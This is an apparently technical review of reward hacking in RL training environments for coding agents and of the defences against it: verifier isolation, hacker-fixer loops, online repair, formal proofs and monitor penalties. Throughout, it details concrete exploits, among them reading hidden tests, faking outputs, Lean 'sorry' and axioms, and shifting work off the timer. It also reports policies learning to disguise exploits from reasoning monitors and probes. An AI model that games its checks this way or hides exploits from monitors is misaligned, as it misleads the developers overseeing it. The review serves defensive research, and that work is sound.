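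Zeng and colleagues compare the full loop's 63.1 percent with 72.5 percent for a single repair, but that repair skipped the checks and rejected more valid work. A single repair with the checks, at 83.3 percent, is the fairer comparison. But the loop spent about six times as much on model calls, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation rather than from attacking each new version.

### Repairs that reject valid work

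Repairs can make a task reject legitimate solutions. After Zhong and colleagues hardened their 77 Terminal-Bench tasks in the earlier study, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary attempts that passed fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In a task about debugging logistic regression, a standard statistical method, attackers had faked the signal that the calculation had finished, so the fixer added a check that compared the program's gradients with those of a reference. The check stopped the attack but also rejected programs that added regularization, a common and legitimate change to the formula. Testing the repair with a solver won't expose this problem if the solver happens to write the same version as the reference.

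On KernelBench, the loop tested patches only against the reference solution, with much worse results. The task instructions show solutions being submitted with load_inline, a function in the PyTorch machine-learning library that compiles custom graphics code from within a Python program. Some attackers had been inspecting the chain of running functions to find the verifier's data, so the fixer disabled the Python tools for doing this. This broke load_inline, which needs the same tools to find the file that called it. The reference solution never calls load_inline, so it kept passing.

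A second patch ran each timed calculation in a new thread to catch programs that do their work in the background. This broke programs that set up their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, because the connection doesn't carry over between threads. Claude Opus 4.7 often wrote programs this way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually let PyTorch manage the connection. At round 11, the verifier accepted 94 percent of Gemini's valid attempts but only 22 percent of Opus's. A patch that looks harmless when tested with one model can therefore reject most of another model's valid attempts. If used in training, such a patch would teach a coding style along with the task.

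When given one valid program that the final verifier had rejected, the fixer, Gemini 3 Flash, found and relaxed both mistaken checks in a single call. The verifier still blocked every test attack.

Models also make simpler mistakes in repairs. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, each meant to fail on a known exploit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 wrongly failed on the reference fix. The causes included a wrong import path and a test that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Rajan then had another model judge which tests blocked their exploits. In a version without the check against the reference fix, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was.

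With the check, the judge reported five repairs, of which two were real, but a mistake in the pipeline spoils the comparison. The results file had changed between runs, so 19 of the 20 exploits that the tests targeted were no longer the confirmed ones, and the software raised no error. A later version of the pipeline ran every new test on both the correct and the incorrect patch and kept only those that distinguished the two. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. Models can therefore repair many flaws when each repair is tested by running it. However, each of these tests is known to stop only one wrong patch, so another exploit of the same task may still pass.

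### Starting from attempts that passed

Developers can also look for exploits in ordinary attempts that have already earned a reward. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, by Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, describes one procedure. A program first flags suspicious actions, such as reading a repository's history or contacting outside servers. One model then classifies the attempt, a second looks for evidence against that verdict, and a third settles any disagreement. On 31 attempts where two human reviewers agreed, the procedure matched their verdict every time. The reviewers disagreed on another eight, so this result covers only the clearer cases.

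After finding an exploit, the team repairs the environment, reruns the recorded exploit and then lets models attempt the task afresh. The new attempts are necessary because a repair can block the recorded exploit but leave another way to get the same information. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a model had read a protected commit from the repository's history. The team removed access to the history, and the recorded command failed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts found it.

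In another case, three models had downloaded a finished description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct from its parts. They found it in different repositories, so blocking individual addresses would not have been enough, and the team cut off all network access. Only one of the new attempts succeeded, but it showed that an honest solution was possible. The team tried its repairs on three tasks in all.

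This approach depends on models exploiting the flaws that developers want to find. In a comparison on SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed exploits on 73 percent of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed and 11 percent of those that its successor, Fable 5.1, passed. For OpenAI's models, the figure fell from 68 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models may be more honest, but the sets of attempts also differed in their access to the history and the network. If the newer models stopped exploiting flaws that remain, an audit of their passes would miss those flaws. A model in training might find them again, which is a reason to keep using attackers instructed to cheat.

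### Getting the policy to reveal its exploits

Developers can use a preliminary training run to give a model practice at finding exploits as well as instructions to do so. They prompt the model to look for unintended ways to earn reward, use any it finds, and mark each one with a fixed word such as "CHEAT" and an explanation. Reinforcement learning makes the model use successful exploits more often, and the developers search the transcripts for the marker. They check that the exploits are real, repair the environments, and continue until no new exploits appear. The real training run then starts with a normal prompt. Developers could also add a reward for each confirmed exploit and a small penalty for false claims.

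This method is appealing because the attacker learns, as the real policy will. In SocioHack, the model in training found more loopholes than its untrained copy. But the researcher who proposed the preliminary run had barely tested it, and only in one environment. The run is most likely to reveal exploits that the model finds by reasoning. If human ratings reward flattery, for example, a policy might learn to flatter without thinking of it as cheating, and any habit it already had would probably go unnoticed.

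Another proposal is to reward the policy for reporting flaws during training. The policy would have a tool for declaring a task hackable, and a confirmed report would earn slightly more than passing the task, perhaps 1.1 instead of 1. To support a report, the policy would explain the exploit and submit two answers that both plainly fail the task and are nearly identical, except that one uses the exploit. If the grader passes only that one, the difference between them demonstrates the flaw. Several judge models would examine the evidence, and a security specialist would confirm their decision.

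The size of the bonus matters. Suppose the reviewers accept a genuine report with probability a, an accepted report earns b, and a rejected one earns nothing. Using the exploit silently earns 1, so reporting pays better only if

a × b > 1.

With a reward of b = 1.1, the reviewers must accept more than 91 percent of genuine reports. If they accept only 80 percent, the reward must be above 1.25. A larger reward increases the incentive to file false reports and to look for flaws in tasks the policy could have solved honestly. To counter this, the proposal includes some environments that developers believe to be secure, where a report suggests overreporting. It also includes some with known flaws, where the policy loses reward if it exploits the flaw without reporting it. This penalty would also make the expected reward for silent exploitation lower than the formula assumes.

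Nobody appears to have tested this scheme. Its incentives apply only to flaws that the policy recognises and can demonstrate, and they might make the policy better at finding exploits in general. Reported flaws would also remain until someone repaired them, so a developer with more reports than its staff could handle would have to withdraw the affected environments or keep rewarding the same discovery.

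## Removing whole classes of exploits by design

Every exploit depends on some kind of access. A policy can fake a test result only if it can change the tests or a program they call, and it can copy an answer only if it can read one. If builders remove that access, every exploit that depends on it stops working, including those no attacker has tried. A patch written in response to one attack, such as the check for a fake xrandr in the virtual-display task, usually blocks less.

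### Grading in a separate sandbox

In the original Terminal-Bench tasks, the tests run in the same container the model worked in, so anything it leaves behind, such as an altered shell or a background process, can affect the grading. Verifier separation prevents this by copying only the files chosen by the task's builder into a fresh container and grading them there. Harbor (2026), a framework for running such tasks, has offered this since May 2026. The builder names the files in the task's settings and asks for a separate verifier.

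How much protection this gives depends on the list. Zeng and colleagues generate the first draft automatically, and it includes the whole application folder. In the Astropy task, that folder contained test files, so a model could replace the real tests with its own, even though grading took place elsewhere. The hacker-fixer loop later cut the list to the one source file that needed fixing. When the loop could repair everything except the lists, 24.2 percent of Claude Opus 5's blind attacks still succeeded at the end, compared with 12.1 percent when it could repair the lists too.

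Where a second container isn't practical, builders can at least make the tests read-only. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes how SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, stored its test files so insecurely that an agent could overwrite them and pass every test. Making the files read-only prevents this, but it doesn't protect the shell, the Python interpreter or the libraries that the tests use.

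### What separation achieves alone

Zeng and colleagues also attacked the tasks after separation but before any other repair. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after this step:

| Tasks and attacker | Blind attacks | Blind attacks with known exploits as hints | Attacks with access to the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 | 95.4 → 18.3 | 99.3 → 96.1 |
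| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 | 88.2 → 3.9 | 82.4 → 89.9 |
| SETA, Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 | 98.7 → 39.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 |
| KernelBench, Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 | 67.9 → 3.8 | 98.1 → 92.5 |
| KernelBench, GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 0.0 | 88.7 → 0.0 | 95.6 → 96.9 |

The known exploits for terminal tasks all rely on a shared container, so separation blocks them. The attackers could still try other exploits, which probably explains most of Opus 5's remaining 18.3 percent success rate. Oddly, Opus 5 succeeded more often without the hints (30.1 percent), perhaps because the hints led it to waste attempts on exploits that no longer worked.

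The best evidence for removing access first is that separation, a single change to the infrastructure, worked far better than patching exploits one at a time in the shared container. After 15 rounds of the loop without separation, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82.0 percent of attempts with the known exploits.

Separation barely affects an attacker that can read the verifier, because it can work out which outputs the tests accept and produce them without doing the task or tampering with anything. Those outputs pass into the second container like any others. This happens on both KernelBench and Terminal-Bench. With separation, Sol's success rate on KernelBench fell to zero when it couldn't see the verifier's code, but was still 96.9 percent when it could. The difference between Sol's zero on KernelBench and Opus 5's 96.1 percent on Terminal-Bench is therefore mainly due to what each attacker knew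 about the verifier.

The effect of separation also depends on the task. It stopped nearly all blind attacks on KernelBench, but many still succeeded on terminal tasks. Most known ways to cheat on KernelBench target the shared system for timing and checking, and the separated version also included a protected timer. On terminal tasks, attackers often submit hollow implementations, which require no special access. KernelBench attacks also counted only if the reported speedup was at least tenfold, so this result doesn't rule out smaller false gains.

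Separation doesn't seem to have made valid solutions fail more often. Opus 5's pass rate on ordinary attempts rose slightly on Terminal-Bench, from 93.1 to 94.4 percent. However, the pass rates exclude tasks that failed after the conversion, so they don't show how many tasks separation breaks. Of 241 SETA tasks, 86 dropped out because the reference solution no longer passed or because the hardening model couldn't solve them.

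### When the verifier has to run the submission

Putting the verifier in a separate container offers less protection if the verifier then runs the policy's code there. In one SETA task, the policy must repair a program that shuts down worker processes, first by requesting that they exit and then by force. After the verifier was moved to a separate container, the attacker still earned full reward by writing fake shutdown messages to a log. The fixer made the verifier observe the processes directly, so the attacker's program rewrote the worker that ignored exit requests to make it exit on request. The fixer added checks on the workers, and the attacker got around those twice with imitation workers. Finally, the fixer ran the submission as a user without permission to change the original worker scripts. The next three attacks failed, and so did all three of Opus 5's later attempts with access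 to the code.

KernelBench has to run every submission to time it. In the separated version, a profiler in another process does the timing, so the submission can't replace the clock. The builder still has to make sure the clock measures all the work. One publicly reported exploit moved the computation to a second GPU queue that the original timer didn't measure. A profiler that records everything on the GPU should catch this, but it missed Opus 5's later trick of moving the work to the CPU.

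Answers can also leak during grading. In the KernelBench task that averages a large array, the attacker's program read the correct outputs from disk while the verifier was running. The fixer made the submission run before those outputs existed. This repair is broad because no submission can copy a file that doesn't exist yet. Builders can likewise keep answers out of version history by copying the old source files into a new repository that has no later history. They also need to look for other copies of the answer, like the hidden test that stayed readable in one SWE-bench Pro container after the history was removed.

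A policy can't store the expected outputs in advance if the test inputs are unpredictable, such as those generated from the random seeds in the patches that Zhong and colleagues collected. But supplying fresh inputs for each timed run can be awkward. In the array-averaging task, each input is about 8 GiB, so the verifier has to create and discard them one at a time.

Changing the seed isn't enough if the answer is almost the same for every random input. Another known KernelBench exploit works on tasks that compute an average error over large arrays. For example, if the error is the mean squared difference between two arrays of independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected result is 1/6. With a million entries, the actual result is typically within about 0.0002 of that. A program can therefore return 1/6 without reading the arrays and pass the verifier, because the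 error is within its tolerance. To prevent this, a builder has to vary the distribution of the numbers as well as the seed.

### Simple measures with ordinary attempts

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested similar measures on models that had no instruction to cheat:

| Measure | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step of the task | 4.4% |
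| Fewer readable files | 4.1% |
| External grader, strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of attempts that completed the task barely changed, from 83.2 percent without the measures to 82.8 percent with all four. To limit file access, the benchmark gives the model a read-only folder with the inputs for the current step, an output folder and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. This removed the index from which o3 had copied its answers, and o3 then solved that task honestly. The reductions from each of the four measures separately add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original 6.5, so the measures must stop some of the same exploits.

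The true reduction may be smaller. Fixed rules identify exploits from the logs, so they could miss a new kind that models turned to after hardening. The 6.5 percent baseline is also higher than the 4.6 percent average of the 13 models' published rates, perhaps because it includes long chains of tasks, where exploits are more common. The models had finished training, so the figures don't measure what a model might learn to exploit if it were trained in these environments.

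### Proofs that a program can check

Some tasks allow a much stronger check because the output can be checked as a formal proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the builder writes a theorem in a formal language, the policy submits a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel needs no stored answer or secret tests, and reading its code does little to help an attacker unless the code has a bug. The same method can cover software if the policy must prove that its program meets a formal specification.

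The theorem may still fail to express what the builder meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A builder who forgets these conventions can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. If the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Program specifications can have gaps too. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

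The software around the kernel can also let a false proof through. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and issues only a warning, so a verifier that checks only for errors would reward an empty proof. A submission can declare a new axiom from which any statement follows, or redefine the symbols in the theorem to make it easy to prove. A well-designed verifier therefore keeps the theorem in a file that the policy can't edit and compiles the submission in a sandbox. It then rechecks the finished proof against the original theorem with a fresh copy of the kernel and allows only the standard axioms.

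Builders can make these changes once for all their Lean tasks, but they have to get each theorem right separately. Lean's kernel could still have bugs, though it is far smaller than the operating system that a terminal task exposes. The main limitation is that few everyday computing tasks have a formal specification. For example, it would be very hard to state as a theorem that a server has a working virtual display.

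### Feedback that an action cannot influence

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a policy that can tamper with every source of feedback. They design the training so that the policy gains nothing by tampering, rather than trying to block it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy receives feedback on the action it takes. If the action corrupts the feedback, the corrupted score reinforces it. In decoupled approval, the policy chooses two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It carries out the first, and a supervisor scores the second, called the *query*. The update makes the query more or less likely, depending on its score.

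Suppose a policy can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score is recorded. At first, the policy chooses each action half the time:

| Training method | Average recorded score for working | Average recorded score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training strongly reinforces tampering. Under decoupled approval, the policy tampers in half of all steps, regardless of which action is queried. This raises the average approval for both working and tampering by 5, so working still averages one point more than tampering.

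The general proof uses the same idea. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of query k in situation s, let c be the amount that the executed action adds to the score, and let π(k | s) be the probability of choosing k. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)].

Because the executed action and the query are independent, tampering contributes E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the average update. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Tampering therefore leaves the average update unchanged, although the corrupted scores make individual updates noisier.

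The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. If an action replaced all scores with a constant, the policy would learn nothing from them. If an action raised only the scores of queries about tampering, those queries would average 5 in the example and queries about working would average 1, so training would reinforce tampering again. A model with command-line access might be able to write a script that does this.

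Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world where the agent can interfere with feedback by pushing blocks. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed well on the task. However, a version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, learned to tamper when the researchers left out a correction for how often it queried each action. The supervisor was a program designed to give accurate approval, and *REALab* acknowledges that its world offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real one.

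Decoupled approval would be hard to use in today's coding environments. Tests score finished work, but this method needs a supervisor who can judge a proposed action, including its long-term effects, without seeing it carried out. A language model could do this for individual commands, but if it mistakenly approved a solution that only appears to work, training would still reinforce that solution.

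### Work that leaves no trace

Isolation protects a check from interference but doesn't make it more thorough. In one terminal task from Zeng and colleagues, the model has to rewrite a script to run in dash, a simpler shell than bash. The attacker instead added a line that restarted the script in bash, and the output was correct. A builder could block this by leaving bash out of the grading container.

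In another task, a script has to clone a disk image. The attacker's script instead created a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. The verifier checked only that the file existed and had the right contents. Separation could make this harder to detect, because the link may become a real copy when the software copies the files into the second container, depending on how it copies them.

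Sometimes the final state doesn't show whether the model did the task as asked. One task asks the model to capture network traffic and report which addresses a program contacts, but the attacker found the addresses in the source code. Both methods can produce the same report. The Terminal-Bench task of overwriting a file before deleting it has the same problem. When honest and fake work leave identical evidence, a verifier has to pass both or reject both, so patching its code won't help.

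Zhong and colleagues point out that the verifier in the deletion task can't reach the underlying file system. A builder might therefore provide a virtual disk whose raw contents the verifier can inspect. Other tasks need evidence collected while the model is working. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* can require a token that the model gets only by running the prescribed tool. According to Harbor, a separate verifier can examine only the copied files, not running processes. Prime Intellect's software partly makes up for this by also collecting evidence from companion containers after it stops the main one. That evidence is more trustworthy than a log in the workspace, as long as the policy can't modify the companion containers.

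Builders can also change the task. If they need only the list of addresses, they can drop the requirement to capture traffic, which makes reading the source code a valid solution. If they want to teach traffic capture, they can use a program that receives its addresses from a server while it runs, so the source code doesn't contain the answer.

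## Repairing environments while training runs

Builders who rely on the starting policy to reveal flaws before training will miss exploits that only a more practised policy would use. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues at the technology company Tencent ran one round of repair on 256 coding tasks before training, and it fixed only nine. The tasks came in eight families, each with its own type of flaw, and in two families the round fixed nothing. One of these leaves the test cases in a readable file. The other lets a submission redefine equality so that a wrong answer counts as equal to the right one.

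A determined attacker finds more exploits, but probably not all of them. *MiMo-V2.6* describes rerunning an attacking agent after each round of repairs until it found no exploit in any environment. Its developers kept auditing during training anyway, because the policy might discover new shortcuts. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent of rollouts, which could still mean hundreds per update in a run with about 25,000 rollouts in each. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, also says that hardening before training is not enough on its own. The team had removed later commits from its repair tasks and cut network access where a task didn't need it. Even so, its policy retrieved an existing solution in 4.3 percent of attempts, and 72 percent of those attempts passed, compared with 60 percent overall.

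### From a suspicious attempt to a patch

Lu and colleagues therefore continue the repairs during training. They train Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks that each require editing a small Python repository in a single response. A run consists of 160 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks.

Every attempt receives whatever reward the current verifier gives it, even if it is plainly an exploit. Four detectors then examine the attempts that passed. They look for:

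- changes to tests or to the tools that run them;
- reads of data files or environment variables that the program shouldn't need;
- custom definitions of equality, or exits before the tests have run;
- a different result when the program runs again in a clean sandbox.

The detectors do not use the model's written reasoning. If they did, exploits the model openly admitted could be repaired sooner than those it explained evasively, which would then earn reward for longer.

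When a detector fires, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, receives the repository, the exploit and the evidence. It has up to three tries at a patch, which may lock the tests, move answers out of reach or add test cases, among other things. The patch must pass three gates:

1. The instruction, the function signatures and the scored tests remain intact.
2. The exploits that triggered the repair now fail.
3. The reference solution still passes, and so do earlier attempts that raised no alarm.

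Training continues during this process. Once a patch passes, the system applies the same structural change to similar tasks. These transfers have to pass only the first and third gates, since the similar tasks may have no recorded exploit to replay. In the main run, 11 patches written in response to exploits led to 341 transfers, and the patches and transfers together covered all 256 tasks.

If the detectors miss an exploit, it joins the stored attempts that patches must continue to accept. The third gate would then reject any patch that blocked the exploit.

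### Two propositions and their assumptions

Lu and colleagues prove that their method gives the policy no reason to disguise an exploit at the current update. To see why, separate an attempt into its executable code and its text, meaning the reasoning and the comments. The reward depends only on the code and the current version of the environment, so two attempts with the same code earn the same reward however the model describes them. A penalty from a monitor that reads the text works differently. Let r be the reward for the exploit, and let M be 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 if not. For fixed code, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters is

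∇E[r(1 − M)] = −r ∇E[M],

so training favours whatever wording lowers the chance of a flag.

The proof compares different texts for the same code. But a model writes its reasoning before its code, and reasoning that leads to an exploit gets reinforced along with the exploit. The proof also doesn't cover concealment in the code itself. Only exploits that the detectors miss keep earning reward for long, so over many updates training can favour exploits that evade detection.

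The same proposition applies after a patch. In any group that contains a valid solution, the blocked exploit has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. If the group has no valid solution, the exploit scores like an ordinary failure, and training does not push the policy away from it.

Their other proposition concerns false alarms, in which a detector flags a valid solution. The second gate accepts only a patch that makes the flagged solution fail, and the third accepts only a patch that lets the reference solution pass. If every permitted patch treats all valid solutions alike, no patch can do both, so the environment stays unchanged and the flagged solution keeps its reward. In practice, 448 false alarms led to repair jobs in two runs with 29,709 valid passing attempts, and the gates rejected every resulting patch.

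The assumption that patches treat valid solutions alike doesn't always hold. In Zhong's KernelBench experiment, for instance, one patch broke programs that used load_inline but left the reference solution working. That patch could have passed both gates if a detector had wrongly flagged a program that used load_inline. The stored attempts would have prevented this only if one of them also used load_inline.

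### Repair compared with penalties and filtering

The team made 20 training runs, each with a different set-up. The table gives the average share of training attempts that were successful exploits, followed by two results on 120 new tasks whose flaws nobody had repaired. Pass@8 is the share of these tasks that the policy genuinely solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Method | Exploits in training | Exploits on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
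|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, judge reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, judge reads code only | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, execution detectors | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Drop flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Mask flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| One repair round before training | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| One repair round, patches passed on | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
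| Online repair | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Online repair, patches passed on | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

With online repair and transfer, only about 25 of 40,960 attempts were successful exploits. The policy didn't exploit the new tasks either, although their flaws hadn't been repaired. Reinforcement learning with this defence nearly doubled the policy's Pass@8 from 24.2 percent, whereas training without a defence slightly lowered it.

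The team also tested two types of flaw that hadn't appeared in training, a leaked environment variable and a hidden folder with old test data. The undefended policy exploited them in 26 percent of attempts, and the repaired runs never did. Runs with penalties based on code or execution also had no exploits, so the benefit seems to come from keeping exploits rare during training, whatever the method.

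Penalties fail when the monitor misses exploits and when it flags valid work. The judge that read the reasoning caught less than 1 percent of exploits after update 67. By then, the policy was stealing expected answers from a log and calling it "cache preheating". When the judge saw only the code, without comments, it caught the exploits but also flagged 5.6 percent of valid solutions. Exploits had become so rare that about 86 valid solutions lost their reward for each exploit caught.

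The execution detectors also penalised more than ten times as many valid solutions as exploits. Slow programs were a major cause, because the clean sandbox stopped them after 8 seconds while the full tests allowed 30. A longer limit might have removed much of this method's disadvantage.

Dropping a task after any alarm magnifies a small error rate. If a detector wrongly flags each valid solution with probability α, a task with n valid solutions in a group gets dropped with probability

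1 − (1 − α)^n.

With α = 1.5 percent and n = 16, that is 21 percent each time the task comes up. In the experiment, 251 of the 256 tasks were gone by update 55, which left the policy almost no tasks on which to practise honest work. Exploitation began to rise sharply at update 57.

Masking keeps the task but removes the flagged attempt from the update. If only exploits pass on a hard task, masking them leaves the model nothing to learn from. Lu and colleagues report that 18.2 percent of groups gave no learning signal and attribute this to exploits on hard tasks. If the figure covers the whole run, exploits can't explain most of it. The run had 2,560 groups, so 18.2 percent is about 466 groups, but there were only about 94 successful exploits. The other groups may have contained only failures, or their valid solutions may have been wrongly flagged and masked.

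### When penalties work

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied penalties more closely, with ten runs of each set-up. They also trained Qwen3-4B, but without written reasoning or prior examples of cheating. Their coding tasks had the run_tests() loophole that Deng and colleagues later used. They tried two monitors, a language model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activations. With either monitor, the policy still ended up exploiting the loophole in most runs.

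They also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Even one that was right only 70 percent of the time did at least as well as the real monitors, some of which had been more accurate before training. A policy can learn to trigger a real monitor's mistakes because, unlike random ones, they follow a pattern. In training with the judge, the share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. Three other judges that the policy had never faced also did 30 to 34 percent worse on the same runs.

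The rewards explain how accurate a monitor has to be. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing, and a flagged attempt loses 3. If the monitor is right with probability p and the policy can solve a task honestly with probability s, the average rewards are

exploit: 3.5 − 3p
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − p).

Wong and colleagues calculate that with a monitor accuracy of p = 0.9 and a solve rate of s = 0.35, an exploit earns a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. At s = 0.2, which is about the policy's solve rate at the start of training, both earn 0.8. So a monitor that is accurate enough for moderately difficult tasks can be too weak for hard ones. This fits their finding that, without any monitor, all ten runs on hard problems ended in exploitation, compared with six out of ten on easier ones.

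Heavier penalties suppressed more exploitation, but they also led the policy to shift its internal activations to evade the probe. In the harshest setup, which doubled the penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed and produced almost only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts stopped the shift in activations, but the policy still found exploits that the probe had missed from the start.

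Better design can help a great deal. In another environment, the policy earned reward by filling biographies with invented facts. A basic judge didn't reduce this at all, but easier tasks and a more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging together stopped it completely.

*The Verification Horizon* reports a more favourable result for penalties, using agents that work over many steps. Its monitor checks each attempt against a list of known shortcuts, such as opening the original fix online, and a reviewing model adds new patterns to the list as training continues. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and defined what counted as a shortcut, so any exploit the agents had learned to use without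 being flagged would count as honest work.

Penalties are much safer when developers have a reliable check, even if it is too resource-intensive to run on every attempt. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) run such a check first on groups where few attempts pass, because an exploit that is the only pass in its group has the largest advantage. In their coding environment, a passing attempt gets a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure gets 0.5. A caught exploit gets −2.5, which is 3 below a failure, just as a pass is 3 above. If all the passing attempts in a group are exploits, this penalty makes their advantages negative, whereas scoring them as failures would only reduce their advantages to zero.

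Li and colleagues started from a policy that already used exploits in 24 percent of attempts. Checking about a third of the passing attempts drove exploitation close to zero within ten updates in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, exploitation late in training remained between 36 and 52 percent. When Lu and colleagues gave the method access to the true results, exploitation was 0.17 percent and Pass@8 was 40.0 percent. They note that most repositories come only with their own tests, so no such check exists for them.

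### One round before training was nearly enough

The single repair round before training had very different results when the system also applied its patches to other tasks. It wrote six patches directly and transferred them to 186 more tasks, which secured six of the eight families. Exploitation in the training run that followed was 0.05 percent, slightly less than with online repair.

The other 64 tasks were still exploitable and accounted for 14 of the run's 19 successful exploits. Lu and colleagues suggest that repairing three quarters of the tasks kept exploitation below the level at which it would spread. The online run without transfer supports this idea. It repaired only the 81 tasks where the detectors had caught something, and exploitation averaged 0.30 percent. Either transferring patches or repairing during training was therefore enough to prevent the collapse, even though some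 flaws remained.

This leaves Pass@8 as the main evidence that online repair teaches more, but the evidence is weak. Online repair scored 46.7 percent compared with 41.7 percent, a difference of six tasks out of 120. On single attempts, the two policies solved almost the same share, 19.7 and 19.3 percent. Each set-up had only one training run, and all runs used the same random seed. The published confidence intervals overlap even though they account only for the choice of test tasks, and not for the variation between training runs, which both Wong's and Deng's teams found to be large.

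On the other hand, the experiment may understate what repair before training can do. The round fixed only flaws that the starting policy could find. An attacker instructed to cheat, like the one in the hacker-fixer loop, might well have noticed a readable file of test cases. But 160 updates is a short run, and the 64 open tasks might have caused more trouble in a longer one. If so, repairs during training would be valuable for catching flaws that the first audit missed.

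### Late patches and a late rescue

Patches kept exploitation low even when they took effect late. Exploitation averaged 0.21 percent when the team delayed each accepted patch by 20 updates, and 0.38 percent when they delayed it by 50. Pass@8 was 45.0 percent with the shorter delay and 39.2 percent with the longer one, but the team ran each only once, so it's unclear whether the delay caused the drop.

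The delays did not raise the exploitation rate, because exploitation takes off late in this testbed, at update 72 without a defence. In Prime Intellect's experiment with planted words, the most common word reached half the texts within 18 updates. A patch arriving 50 updates after discovery would have been far too late there.

Repair helped much less when the policy had already learned to cheat. Lu and colleagues took a policy from the run in which the judge read its reasoning and trained it for another 80 updates with online repair. Exploitation on the training tasks fell from 88.3 percent to zero within two updates, which is too fast for the policy's behavior to have changed. Their measure counts only successful exploits, so it falls to zero as soon as the patches block them, even if the policy keeps attempting them.

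On the 120 unrepaired tasks, the rescued policy still exploited in 85.7 percent of attempts, and its Pass@8 was only 25.8 percent. Blocking exploits may have been too weak a correction, since a blocked exploit scores the same as an honest failure in groups without a valid solution. The penalties in Li's experiment discouraged exploits in those groups and changed the policy quickly, but that policy started out much less corrupted, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Developers who repair environments late in a run also need to test the policy on unrepaired ones, or they may wrongly conclude that it has stopped trying to exploit when the repairs are only blocking it.

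### Adding tests where coverage is thin

To study specification gaps, the team built 32 more tasks where all the usual protections were already in place but the tests covered only two or three examples. Further isolation repaired none of them, but Qwen3-32B repaired 30 when it could write additional tests.

One of these tasks takes a whole number a and requires computing the greatest common divisor of a XOR b and a AND b (both bitwise operations) for each smaller positive number b, then returning the largest result. The tests used a = 3 and a = 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy's program returned 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, but the right answer for a = 15 is 5, because b = 5 gives 10 and 5, whose greatest common divisor is 5. None of the four detectors could catch the program, because it touched no protected file and gave the same result in a clean sandbox.

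A fifth detector checks whether passing programs from the same group give different answers. It generates five new inputs from the instruction and runs the programs on them. If their answers differ, and the task has only one right answer, at least one program is wrong. The repair model then proposes boundary inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs for the new tests. If all the programs give the same answer, the detector checks it against the instruction. A mistake that every program shares is harder to catch this way, and a task with several valid answers could cause false alarms.

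In training runs of 60 updates, the results were:

| Set-up | Repairs during training | Exploits in training | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 0 | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Online repair, original four detectors | 1 | 22.2% | 35.0% |
| Online repair, fifth detector added | 88 | 2.1% | 35.0% |

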